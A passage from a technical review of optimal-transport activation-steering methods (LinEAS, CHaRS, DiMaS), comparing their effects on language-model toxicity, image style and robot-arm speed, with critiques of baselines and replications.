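LinEAS, a later method by Rodríguez and colleagues, trains the maps of all layers together. Each map still has one slope and one intercept per coordinate. Let $u^{(i)}_{\ell j}$ be the i-th smallest value of coordinate j at layer ℓ when the source sentences run through the edited model, and $v^{(i)}_{\ell j}$ the i-th smallest value when the target sentences run through the unedited one. The training loss is

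$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u^{(i)}_{\ell j}-v^{(i)}_{\ell j}\big)^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distances over all coordinates and layers. A training step works as follows:

1. Run the source sentences through the model with every map switched on.
2. Sort the values of each coordinate and compute the loss against the stored, sorted target values.
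3. Compute how the loss depends on every slope and intercept, including the effects on later layers, and adjust them all slightly.

An optional penalty pushes slopes toward 1 and intercepts toward 0, which leaves many coordinates unedited.

The preprint compares LinEAS with Activation Transport's affine map using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. It reports the percentage of toxic continuations on the earlier prompts and on TET, a set of 2,546 prompts written to be harder:

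| Model | Unedited, earlier prompts / TET | Activation Transport | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 / 23.09 | 1.50 / 13.88 | 1.07 / 12.70 |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00 / 13.39 | 1.60 / 7.76 | 0.73 / 4.02 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 / 18.62 | 2.23 / 11.08 | 2.30 / 12.09 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92 / 25.16 | 2.25 / 16.04 | 1.88 / 15.39 |

LinEAS was clearly better on Gemma2-2B, somewhat better on the two Qwen models and no better on DeepSeek-7B. It raised perplexity by less than 0.7 and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point. Training LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Activation Transport. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS came close to a version of the model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. That fine-tuning took 5,940 seconds and used the toxicity classifier itself as the reward.

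The two methods edited different places in the network, since each used the type of layer that suited it best, so part of the gap may come from the location. The table also doesn't show how much the slopes contribute, because it lacks a version of LinEAS that trains only the intercepts. The preprint does include a difference-in-means method, which on Gemma2-2B had no effect at one layer and reduced MMLU accuracy to 26.9%, close to guessing, when applied at all layers. But unlike the mean shift in the earlier paper, this method does not refit its vectors from layer to layer.

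On Qwen-7B, a sparsity penalty that limited edits to about 1% of the coordinates kept the reduction in toxicity and improved both perplexity and MMLU. Joint training made edits easier to combine. Rodríguez and colleagues learned separate maps for five concepts on Gemma2-2B and applied them in pairs. Both concepts appeared in 19% of the generated sentences with LinEAS and a sparsity penalty, in 1.3% with Activation Transport and in 17% when the prompt asked for them. When only one concept was applied, it appeared in 82% of sentences with Activation Transport and in 73% with LinEAS without the penalty.

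For image styles, LinEAS and Activation Transport had almost the same CLIP scores, at 0.30 and 0.29. The difference was larger in a human evaluation, where ten participants chose the image that best combined prompt and style while staying faithful to the original. They preferred LinEAS in 63% of 1,000 judgements and chose either Activation Transport or the classifier-direction shift in the rest.

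*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on LinEAS, reports that one-dimensional losses worked better than Sinkhorn divergences, which compare whole activation vectors. The likely reason is the curse of dimensionality, since there were only 32 vectors per side.

### What coordinate-wise matching leaves out

Matching each coordinate separately does not match how the coordinates vary together. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the source and target sets are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. The correlation between the coordinates is 0.9 in the source and −0.9 in the target. Each coordinate already has the right distribution, so the affine map of Activation Transport changes nothing and the LinEAS loss for the layer is zero, but the squared Wasserstein distance between the two sets is 2.26.

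The sum of the one-dimensional squared distances is never larger than the full squared distance, so a low loss does not guarantee that the two sets are close. A line fitted to sorted pairs never has a negative slope, and scaling a coordinate by a positive factor does not change its correlations with the others. If the edit applies to every value, Activation Transport therefore preserves all the source set's correlations at that layer, which number 2,653,056 for 2,304 coordinates. The edit can still change correlations in later layers, because those layers mix the coordinates.

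The result also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the two-coordinate example by 45 degrees removes the correlations and changes the variances to 1.9 and 0.1 in the source and 0.1 and 1.9 in the target. The coordinate-wise map is then optimal. The full Gaussian map gives the same edit in any rotated coordinate system, but it requires covariances that the available samples can rarely determine.

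Neither type of map handles clusters well. Several clusters in the full space can overlap into a single peak on every axis. Rodríguez and colleagues consider a straight line suitable because the activations they examined mostly have a single peak per coordinate, but this doesn't rule out clusters. An affine map also preserves midpoints, so a source cluster halfway between two others stays halfway between them after the edit, wherever the target clusters are.

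## Experiments with Sinkhorn plans between clusters

An affine map applies the same transformation to every activation, so it cannot move each cluster independently. Abdullaev and colleagues try to remove this limit with CHaRS, which stores one displacement per source cluster. They presented it at ICML 2026 and released their code, which another researcher used to test it against a plain mean shift.

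### How CHaRS builds its map

1. Run k-means on the source activations and, separately, on the target activations, with K clusters on each side. Record the centre of each cluster and its share of the activations.
2. Fill a K × K cost matrix with the squared distances between source centres and target centres.
3. Run the Sinkhorn algorithm on this matrix, with the cluster shares as the row and column sums.
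4. Take the vector from each source centre to its barycentric projection as the displacement of that cluster.
5. For a new activation, mix the displacements, giving more weight to larger and nearer clusters, and add α times the result.

With one cluster per side, the result is the difference in means. With four, the plan has 16 entries and takes almost no time to compute. CHaRS doesn't noticeably slow generation either. On 100 harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processed 5,487 tokens per second with CHaRS and 5,493 with a single steering vector.

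Suppose the sources lie at 0, 1, 20 and 21 and the targets at 2, 4, 25 and 27. With two clusters per side, the source centres are 0.5 and 20.5 and the target centres are 3 and 26. A sharp plan matches the lower source cluster to the lower target cluster and the upper to the upper, which gives displacements of 2.5 and 5.5. The difference in means is 4, so a mean shift moves the lower cluster too far and the upper one not far enough. Blurring the plan can remove the sharp plan's advantage. If ε equals the median cost (c = 1), 6% of each cluster's mass goes to the wrong target cluster, and the displacements become 3.9 and 4.1.

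The theory behind the method models each set of activations as a mixture of Gaussians. The optimal transport cost between two such mixtures has no general formula, but Julie Delon and Agnès Desolneux showed in 2020 that if the plan must also be a mixture of Gaussians, the problem reduces to finding a finite plan between the components. The cost of each pair is then the squared Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians. Restricting the plan in this way can only raise the minimum cost. If paired components have the same covariance, the cost is the squared distance between their centres, as in step 2.

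Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own diagonal covariance matrix, so that the map rescales each coordinate as well as shifting it. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this did worse than plain shifts with both one cluster and five. They suspect the samples were too small. With five clusters, each variance was estimated from about 80 to 100 activations, so sampling error alone would throw off a typical scaling factor by about 10%.

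*IDEEA* (2026) also runs k-means on both sides, separately for each attention head (one of several parallel units inside a layer). It starts from equal numbers of clusters, pairs them one to one and picks a direction for each token. Under any transport plan, the displacements average to the difference in means, but here they need not, because one-to-one pairing does not account for cluster sizes.

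### The case for several clusters

A concept such as toxicity covers insults, threats and slurs, whose activations may lie in different regions. To show that such regions exist, Abdullaev and colleagues used k-means to group the last-token activations of harmful instructions in Gemma2-9B-Instruct into ten clusters. People then gave the clusters labels such as "theft and fraud planning" and "deception and misinformation".

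The labels fit the examples, but all four examples in the theft cluster begin with "Outline a" and all four in the deception cluster begin with "Write a", so the clusters may reflect the form of the request as much as its subject. Even if the clusters are real, they need separate shifts, rather than one mean shift, only when the vectors from the source clusters to their proper targets differ.

In a test, transport matching suppressed refusals better than nearest-neighbour or uniform matching, but its lead over nearest-neighbour matching was small when each method used its best number of clusters.

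### Results on toxicity and image style

In their toxicity experiment, Abdullaev and colleagues followed the procedure of Rodríguez and colleagues, fitting the layers in order and testing on 1,000 prompts. They compared CHaRS with Activation Transport's affine map. The second judge in the table is Llama3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | Toxic, second judge | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
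|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | none | 2.93 ± 0.52% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.03% |
| | affine map | 0.67 ± 0.05% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.77% |
| | CHaRS | 0.53 ± 0.12% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.69% |
| Llama3-8B | none | 4.80 ± 0.57% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.52% |
| | affine map | 1.93 ± 0.39% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.64% |
| | CHaRS | 1.23 ± 0.12% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 3.43 ± 0.52% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.26% |
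| | affine map | 1.80 ± 0.51% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.65% |
| | CHaRS | 1.03 ± 0.19% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.41% |

CHaRS left 21% less toxicity than the affine map on Gemma2-2B, 36% less on Llama3-8B and 43% less on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma2-2B, that means about five toxic continuations per 1,000 instead of about seven, and the ranges overlap. The gaps on the larger models are more convincing. A variant that keeps only the main directions in which the displacements differ gave similar results.

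In the table, CHaRS raised perplexity by two to four and a half times as much as the affine map did. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by a further 1.1 points on Gemma2-2B and by about 0.2 points on the other two models. These results contradict the paper's claim that CHaRS does not harm general language ability relative to the affine map. The table has only one setting per method, so it doesn't show whether a stronger affine edit would have reached the same toxicity with the same changes in perplexity and accuracy.

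The table also omits a mean shift, which Rodríguez and colleagues had found about as effective against toxicity as their affine map. In their runs on Llama3-8B, toxicity fell to 24% of the unedited model's level with the mean shift and 23% with the affine map. In the runs of Abdullaev and colleagues, it fell to 26% with CHaRS and 40% with the affine map. The two sets of runs may differ in their details, but much of CHaRS's lead seems to come from the affine map doing worse in the second set.

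The image experiment used FLUX.1 [Dev], an image generator, with 512 captions as the source and the same captions with style words added as the target. For the cyberpunk style, CHaRS reached its best style score at a strength of 0.8 and kept the images close to their captions. The affine map needed higher strengths, and its images drifted further from the captions. In a separate evaluation, 44 people compared pairs of images, one from each method. They preferred CHaRS in these shares of the comparisons:

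| Question | Cyberpunk | Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Which image fits the style better? | 54.3% | 78.9% |
| Which image fits the caption better? | 59.8% | 63.1% |

The reported standard deviations are between 2.9 and 4.5 points, so the result for cyberpunk style is close to an even split. The preference for CHaRS's sketches is very clear, which is good evidence that CHaRS beats the affine map on one style. The experiment again did not include a mean shift for comparison.

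### Makarov's comparison with a mean shift

In October 2026, Makarov made the missing comparison for toxicity, using Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, an IBM model of similar size. Makarov fitted every map to 2,000 toxic comments and 2,000 comments with no toxicity label, all from the Jigsaw collection. Each edited model then continued 3,000 toxic prompts by up to 50 tokens, always using the most likely next token. Most tests edited a single layer halfway through the model.

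The main measure of toxicity was the average score from toxic-bert, a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments. Makarov measured perplexity with a separate language model. Makarov also counted how many of the four-word sequences in each continuation were distinct, because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

Comparing maps at equal strength can be misleading because a map that moves activations further removes more toxicity but also damages the text more. To compare fluency at the same reduction in toxicity, Makarov also ran the mean shift at strengths up to 6 and read off its perplexity at the toxicity each cluster map had reached. The toxicity differences called significant below remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

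### The released settings

The CHaRS paper does not state its settings for toxicity, so Makarov took them from the released code. The code averages the activations of each text, forms four clusters per side, and uses c = 1 and a bandwidth of σ = 1. The bandwidth controls how fast a cluster's weight falls with distance.

Makarov ran this code on every layer, as its authors do, and compared it with a mean shift on every layer. The criterion, which Makarov set before the run but did not register publicly, was that the 90% interval for the difference had to lie within ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity. All eight tests met it:

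| Model | Strength | Toxicity, CHaRS relative to mean shift | Perplexity, CHaRS relative to mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to +1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to +0.4) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to +3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 0.5 | +3.1% (−0.1 to +6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 1 | +1.2% (−3.1 to +5.7) | +0.2% (−0.6 to +0.9) |

For a single layer, toxicity also did not differ significantly between the two edits at strengths 1, 2 or 3. At strength 2, the two edits produced identical continuations for 54% of the prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

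The one exception came when Makarov fitted the maps to the last token of each comment instead of the average. The same settings then left 34% less toxicity than the mean shift on Granite at strength 3, but there was no significant difference on Gemma.

### Why the bandwidth decides whether the plan matters

A cluster map can differ from the mean shift only where an activation's weights differ from the cluster shares, and at the released settings they barely differ. The four centres are averages of whole texts and lie close together, while individual tokens lie far from all of them. Makarov found that the median token's distance from the source mean is 1.8 to 3.6 times the largest distance between any two centres. A token that far away is nearly the same distance from all four centres, so the largest kernel weight was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The average displacement was within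 3% of the difference in means.

Adding a second dimension to the earlier example shows the same effect. A token at 0 along the line and 50 units off it has squared distances of 2,500.25 and 2,920.25 to the source centres at 0.5 and 20.5. With the sharp plan and σ = 1, the clusters get weights of 54% and 46%, so the token moves by 3.9, almost the same as the mean shift of 4. With σ = 0.1, the weights are 84% and 16%, and the token moves by 3.0, closer to its own cluster's shift of 2.5.

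Makarov measured how much the displacement varied between tokens over a wide range of settings. Narrowing the bandwidth from 10 to 0.1 increased this variation by a factor of 71 to 90, while changing the number of clusters or ε altered it by a factor of at most 3.7. Tuning ε while the bandwidth is wide therefore hardly affects the model.

### A map with narrow routing and a sharp plan

Makarov built a map that could differ from the mean shift. It uses individual tokens, up to 16 per comment, which gives about 30,000 activations per class. It has 32 clusters per side, a sharp plan (c = 0.01) and narrow routing (σ = 0.1). Even with narrow routing, a token's largest cluster weight averages only about a third.

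The table compares this cluster map with a mean shift fitted to the same tokens. Negative numbers mean the cluster map did better. The offensive-language classifier was trained on tweets, and ToxiGen is a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech.

| Measure | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
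| Toxicity, offensive-language classifier | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| Toxicity, ToxiGen classifier | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |
| Perplexity at matched toxicity (toxic-bert) | −3.4% | −7.2% | −7.2% | −12.5% |

Across three random starts of k-means, the reduction at strength 3 was 37 to 39% on Gemma and 51 to 61% on Granite. Out of 3,000 continuations, unedited Gemma produced about 465 with a toxic-bert score of at least 0.5, and unedited Granite about 615. The mean shift lowered these counts to 50 and 128, and the Sinkhorn plans lowered them to 26 and 30. Tests at other layers gave similar results, except that the advantage disappeared at strength 3 in an early layer of Gemma.

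The cluster map has an advantage over the mean shift only with strong edits. At strength 1 the two maps did not differ significantly. At strength 3 the cluster map's perplexity on Granite was 17% higher than the mean shift's, but the mean shift needed a strength of about 4.4 to remove as much toxicity and was then less fluent than the cluster map. At strength 3 every map also damaged ordinary text, raising perplexity by 23 to 37% on 3,000 non-toxic prompts.

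On Granite, the advantage holds under all three classifiers in the table at both strengths. The evidence is weaker on Gemma, where the offensive-language classifier shows a significant difference only at strength 3 and ToxiGen shows none. Toxic-bert and the maps were both trained on Jigsaw comments, so the maps may remove exactly the words that toxic-bert detects. When toxicity was matched using JEV, a commercial judge, instead, the fluency gain at strength 3 was 4.8% on Gemma and 6.4% on Granite.

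Most of the largest clusters hold function words and other common words, while those with the longest displacements hold profanity, slurs and strings of repeated symbols. K-means thus grouped tokens largely by their role in a sentence and did not separate kinds of toxic comment, such as threats and insults. Part of the gain on Gemma could come simply from the model using fewer swear words.

### How a large ε destroys the text

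Once the routing is narrow, the plan affects the model's output and the choice of ε becomes critical. In Makarov's sharp plan, each source cluster sends its mass to about two target clusters. At c = 0.1, each source cluster spreads its mass over five or six, and the generated text is still about as good. At c = 1, it spreads its mass over 24 to 28 of the 32, and at strength 3 the text collapses into repeated fragments or drifts off topic. The share of distinct four-word sequences falls to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite, compared with about 0.9 for the mean shift.

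Perplexity and toxicity scores partly hid this failure, so a researcher who chose ε by these two measures alone could easily pick the broken map. On Gemma, the median perplexity at c = 1 fell from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3, because loops of short words are easy to predict. Broken text also gets lower toxicity scores from a classifier. On Granite at strength 2, the map with c = 1 left 36% less toxicity than the one with c = 0.01.

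Makarov suggests a geometric cause but did not test it. A heavily blurred plan sends every cluster to the target mean $m_t$, so the displacement of cluster i is close to $m_t-a_i$, where $a_i$ is its centre. If narrow routing gives an activation at $a_i$ the whole of this displacement, the edit takes it to

$$m_t+(1-\alpha)(a_i-m_t).$$

At α = 1 all the clusters land on the target mean. At α = 3 they land on the other side, twice as far from it as they started. In the two-cluster example, where the target mean is 14.5, the source centres at 0.5 and 20.5 would move to 42.5 and 2.5, which reverses their order and doubles the distance between them.

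Real routing is softer, so the effect is milder. Makarov measured the component of the displacement perpendicular to the difference in means. At c = 1, its median length was 0.72 to 0.94 times the length of the difference in means, compared with 0.29 to 0.44 at c = 0.01. With wide routing, as in the released code, these perpendicular components largely cancel, which explains why c = 1 is harmless there.

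### A nearly constant map also wins

The gain from the narrow map may not come from moving different tokens by different vectors. Makarov built another map from the same 32 clusters and the same sharp plan, but with a wide bandwidth and without weighting the clusters by size. Every cluster then gets nearly the same weight, so every token moves by nearly the same vector. Because the clusters differ in size, this vector is 4 to 10% longer than the difference in means along that direction, and it points slightly to one side.

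This nearly constant map left 22% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma at strength 2 and 30% less at strength 3. On Granite, it left 14% and 29% less. Part of this comes from the extra length, which would account for roughly a 20% reduction on Gemma at strength 3 and 8% on Granite, judging by how quickly toxicity falls as the mean shift gets stronger. The rest presumably comes from the slightly different direction.

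On Granite, the narrow map still left clearly less toxicity than the nearly constant one. On Gemma, the two did not differ significantly in toxicity at strengths 2 and 3, though at strength 3 the narrow map produced more fluent text at matched toxicity. The maps differ both in bandwidth and in whether they take cluster size into account, so even the Granite result does not isolate the benefit of moving different tokens differently.

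Makarov lists several controls that would help but did not run them:

- one vector equal to the narrow map's average displacement, which would show whether the variation between tokens matters
- the same clusters, each paired with its nearest target cluster, or paired at random, which would show whether transport matters
- a separate difference in means within each token cluster

Makarov also did no human evaluation and chose some settings after pilot runs on the same prompts later used for the tests. The narrow map is a promising edit, but nobody has yet shown that it needs optimal transport.

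### Transfer to quantised models

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, which also changes its activations slightly. In Makarov's models, the 4-bit format NF4 moved the average activations of the fitting texts by 7 to 11%, and the 8-bit format INT8 moved them by 2 to 3%. A map fitted to the original model might therefore not suit the quantised one.

At strength 3, the narrow map removed 88 to 92% of the toxicity of the unedited model at the same precision. It left 29 to 46% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 56 to 60% less on Granite. Refitting the map to the 4-bit model did not significantly reduce toxicity compared with transferring the original map. Transferring it instead of refitting could still add a small amount of toxicity, which the 95% intervals put at no more than 14% of what the mean shift leaves.

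The mean identity helps explain this stability. When the weights account for cluster size and the bandwidth is wide, the average displacement must stay close to the difference in means. Refitting on the 4-bit model changed both by 11 to 13%. Without the size weights, the average displacement is not constrained in this way, and restarting k-means with another random seed was enough to change it by 12 to 29%.

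Compression can also affect toxicity by itself. The 4-bit format made the unedited Granite model 12% more toxic. The increase on Gemma was 8%, which was not significant after correction.

### How far the two papers disagree

Abdullaev and colleagues report a clear gain over an affine map, while Makarov finds no gain over a mean shift. Both results can be right, because the baselines differ. Gemma-2-2B is the only model in both studies, and it showed the smallest reported advantage over the affine map, at 21%. Makarov's margin of 10% was tight enough to detect an effect of that size. Makarov did not test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, for which the reported gains are larger. Makarov also used the most likely next token, whereas the earlier study sampled.

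Makarov also ran the affine map and saw no advantage for CHaRS over it, but did not test this formally. Editing every layer of Gemma raised its perplexity on human-written text by 24 to 26%, compared with 1.5 to 7.2% in published work with Wikipedia text. The gap may come from the difference in text or from some other difference between these runs and the published ones.

Part of the reported gain could come from the affine map's restriction to the recorded range. CHaRS has no such restriction, so it may shift activations further, which would lower toxicity and raise perplexity, as in the table for the three models. Testing an unrestricted mean shift on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would be a simple way to check this.

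The CHaRS group appears not to have replied to Makarov's test as of early December 2026, but a later paper from the group contains a relevant comparison. In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT toward particular answers to multiple-choice questions while the prompt discouraged those answers. The table gives the average probability of the intended answer on 50 test questions per behaviour.

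| Behaviour | Unedited | Single vector | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.1% | 33.8% | 38.8% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| Coordinating with other AI systems | 8.7% | 39.5% | 35.6% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

No method had much effect on two further behaviours. The CHaRS results varied by only about 0.1 points over three random starts of k-means, but this doesn't include variation from the choice of questions, so the small differences between methods could be due to chance. On hallucination, the single vector added 20 points and CHaRS added fewer than two. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so clustering can also make an edit much weaker.

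## An experiment with plans between individual activations in robot policies

Clustering keeps a transport problem small, but activations near the same centre then move in much the same way. In July 2026, Khayatan and colleagues published DiMaS, a method that skips clustering and uses plans between thousands of individual activations to make a robot arm move slower, faster, lower or higher.

### Robot policies and denoising

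A vision-language-action model takes camera images, the robot's own position and a written instruction, and outputs movements for the robot. The two models in this experiment each have two parts. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, turns random noise into a short sequence of movements in ten denoising steps. At step m, the action expert f computes a correction from the current noisy movements $a_m$ and the vision-language model's activations c, and a tenth of this correction goes into the next version:

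$$a_{m+1}=a_m+\tfrac{1}{10}\,f(a_m,m,c).$$

The action expert is a transformer with its own layers. At each layer and each denoising step, it computes one activation per movement in the sequence. DiMaS edits these activations.

The smaller model, SmolVLA, has a vision-language model with 256 million parameters. It predicts 50 movements, carries out only the first and then predicts again. The larger model, π0.5, has a vision-language model with three billion parameters and an action expert with 300 million. It carries out ten movements before it predicts again.

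Khayatan and colleagues tested both in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Each suite they used has ten tasks, with 50 starting arrangements per task. The Object and Spatial tasks involve picking things up and placing them. Goal also includes pushing objects and operating a stove, and LIBERO-10 has longer tasks with several stages.

### How DiMaS builds and applies its maps

1. Record activations at the second-to-last layer of the action expert, separately for each denoising step. Label each one with the speed of its movement, which is the length of the arm's displacement.
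2. Keep the slowest quarter and the fastest quarter. To slow the arm down, the fast activations are the source and the slow ones the target. To speed it up, the roles are reversed.
3. Solve one transport plan per denoising step, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
4. While the robot runs, check each activation with the classifier. If it belongs to the source set, find the nearest recorded source activation and move the new activation halfway to that neighbour's destination.

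Fifty episodes from the Object suite gave about 3,500 activations per side. Since each side is a quarter of the data, the full recording has about 14,000 activations, or 280 per episode. Successive movements in an episode resemble each other, so there are far fewer independent samples.

The paper doesn't specify how the plan determines a destination. David and Vayer's source code shows that the POT function Khayatan and colleagues used returns only the factors Q, R and g. Barycentric projection is the usual next step, but picking the target that receives the most mass would also fit the paper's description. The two rules agree when the plan is one-to-one, but when it splits an activation's mass among several targets, only picking the largest share always gives a recorded activation.

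An edit at one denoising step also changes the noisy movements that reach the next step. Rodríguez and colleagues dealt with the same problem between layers by refitting each map with the earlier ones switched on. Khayatan and colleagues don't describe any refitting, so their later maps probably receive activations that differ from those they were fitted to.

### Results in the simulator

The comparison included a mean shift, a regression shift and a change to the instruction, such as adding "Do this slowly." Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) had introduced the regression shift in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. It starts from a linear prediction of the speed, $w\cdot h+b$, and makes the smallest change to h that brings the prediction to a chosen value s:

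$$T(h)=h+\big(s-w\cdot h-b\big)\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

None of these baselines worked reliably. Many left the speed or height unchanged, and attempts to increase it often had the same effect as attempts to decrease it. DiMaS could increase or decrease speed on both models, and vertical movement on π0.5. Success rates stayed close to the unedited policy's when DiMaS changed speed but fell when it changed vertical movement. In the Object suite, for example, an arm that moves less vertically may stay too low to lift an object into the basket.

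Khayatan and colleagues then tested how well the maps transfer. They fitted the maps to one task, to all the tasks in a suite, to some of a suite's tasks with the others held out, or to a different suite. They always tested the maps on starting arrangements or tasks not used to fit them. The table shows where the change was significant at the 1% level.

| Edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | everywhere except transfer to Goal from another suite (p = 0.032) | everywhere except single tasks in Goal (p = 0.09) |
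| Faster | mainly with maps from the same suite; not on transfer to Spatial (p = 0.49) or Goal (p = 0.57) | some cases |
| Less vertical movement | Object and Spatial; some cases in Goal | Object and Spatial; some cases in Goal |
| More vertical movement | few cases | few cases |

Each row covers 24 tests, across two models, three suites and four kinds of transfer. Slowing was significant in 22 of them, which is strong evidence of a real effect. About one of all 96 tests would reach the 1% level by chance, so a few successes at raising the arm's vertical movement are only weak evidence of an effect.

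The transfer between suites is surprising for a method based on lookup. The arm still slows down even though half of each edited activation comes from recordings of a different kind of task. Activations this late in the action expert may mostly encode the movement rather than the task.

On LIBERO-10, the slowing edit lowered mean speed by 0.024 and the success rate from 96% to 90%, so the robot failed two and a half times as often. Khayatan and colleagues consider this drop in success small. Failures could also have lowered the measured speed, because an arm that gets stuck has a low average speed. Comparing only successful episodes would rule this out.

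Success with π0.5 began to fall noticeably only above a strength of α = 0.5, while success with SmolVLA fell earlier and less regularly. At strengths of 0.7 and 1, success fell sharply, perhaps because the lookup discards details of the current scene that the neighbour lacks.

The effect also depends on which layer is edited. On π0.5, slowing the arm worked best in layers 15 to 17. In layers 3 to 9, the same procedure sped the arm up instead, and editing layer 3 lowered success on the Spatial suite to 76%.

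### Why a readable feature can be hard to steer

A linear classifier distinguished fast from slow activations with at most 87% accuracy in SmolVLA's vision-language model. In the deeper layers of the action expert, accuracy exceeded 93% at the first denoising step, and at later steps it was close to 100% in every layer. But shifting the fast activations along the classifier's direction did not make them match the slow ones, so Khayatan and colleagues conclude that speed is linearly decodable but not linearly steerable.

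A simplified activation with three coordinates shows how this can happen. The first two coordinates are the arm's velocity in a plane, and the third is its speed. Fast movements have speed 3, slow ones have speed 1, and both occur equally often in every direction. A classifier can separate them perfectly using the third coordinate. Adding the difference in means changes only that coordinate, because velocities in opposite directions cancel in each mean. If later layers compute the movement from only the first two coordinates, this edit has no effect on the arm.

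The optimal plan pairs each fast movement with the slow movement in the same direction, so it changes the speed and keeps the direction. A fully blurred plan sends everything to the target mean, where the velocity is zero. At strength 0.5, the speeds become:

| Edit | Slowing a movement of speed 3 | Speeding up a movement of speed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact plan | 2 | 2 |
| Fully blurred plan | 1.5 | 0.5 |
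| Mean shift | 3 | 1 |

The blurred plan slows the arm even when the goal is to speed it up. More generally, averaging velocities that point in different directions gives a lower speed than averaging the speeds. This could explain why DiMaS slows the arm more reliably than it speeds it up, if its plans are blurred or its lookup often pairs movements in different directions. Khayatan and colleagues' explanation is that successful runs naturally slow down and lower the arm before grasping or placing an object, so an edit that slows or lowers the arm reinforces what the policy already does. Measuring the angle between each source movement and the movement at its destination would help decide between these explanations.

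In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) show that linear edits can work if their direction depends on the robot's current situation. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that outputs movements directly, without denoising. A probe predicts what a physical quantity, such as a mug's height, will be after a proposed movement. They trace this prediction back through the network's own output layers to find the change in the activation that raises the predicted value fastest.

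Moving the activation along this direction increased the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 test situations. A fixed direction, taken from a probe of the quantity's current value, often moved it the wrong way. When the edits were meant to bring a white mug closer to its plate, the situation-dependent edit reduced the distance by a median of 11.9 millimetres, while the fixed edit increased it by a median of 11.3 millimetres. The experiment covered a single task, so it shows that such directions can exist but not how common they are.

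A feature can also be readable without controlling the policy's behaviour. According to *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), a linear probe identifies the object named in the instruction almost perfectly from the activations of π0.5 and another robot policy, GR00T N1.7, but both policies often fail to choose that object.

Linear edits do work on π0.5 in experiments by Buurmeijer and colleagues. In simulation, the edits raised the share of runs in which the robot grasped a wine bottle by its base from 28% to 73%. On a real robot, they raised the share of grasps that held a coffee mug by its handle from 14% to 74%. With the edits, the arm also obeyed upper and lower limits on lifting height far more often, and task success remained high.

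These results conflict with the DiMaS experiments, where the regression shift performed poorly, but the two experiments differ in how they edit activations and what they measure. Buurmeijer and colleagues edit an activation only when the predicted value lies outside a permitted range, and then bring it just inside. Khayatan and colleagues push the prediction to the edge of the fastest or slowest quarter. They also measure the total vertical movement over an episode rather than the lift height. Their baseline results therefore don't rule out linear control of π0.5.

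An older method, from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), steers robots by overriding the values of selected neurons. When Buurmeijer and colleagues applied it to the same model, π0.5, the arm stayed within the upper height limit in about 74% of runs and within the lower one in none.

### What the solver settings imply

The DiMaS paper's text describes a rank far below the sample size, but its table of settings gives the full rank, about 3,500. At full rank, the factors save neither memory nor time. The regularisation, ε = 0.0001, is also very weak. With POT's rescaled costs, the penalty for a completely concentrated plan exceeds that for a completely spread one by only about 0.0016 times the squared length of the longest activation. Both settings therefore bring the approximate solver's problem close to exact optimal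 transport.

Solving the ten plans took about 85 minutes. Exact matching, at an estimated second per plan, would be roughly 500 times faster.

It is also uncertain how close the solver came to the exact plan. The limit of 5,000 iterations applies only to POT's inner loop, so the plan went through only 100 rounds of improvement. With POT's default random start and a rank of 3,500, each source activation initially sends nearly the same amount of mass to every target, typically with differences of less than 1%. Under barycentric projection, all the destinations therefore start close to the target mean. A hundred rounds may be enough to concentrate the mass on fewer targets, but Khayatan and colleagues don't report the final plan's transport cost or how widely it spreads each activation's mass.

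A comparison with the exact cost would take seconds. Rerunning POT's solver would not reveal a bad start, because by default it uses the same random seed every time. OTT-JAX instead checks convergence by comparing successive values of the objective.

The solver's speed does not affect the robot because the plans are computed before it starts to move. The classifier and the lookup took 0.62 milliseconds per edited denoising step on average. If all ten steps need an edit, that adds 6.2 milliseconds, about an eighth of the 50 milliseconds available for each robot action.

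### Which part of DiMaS does the work

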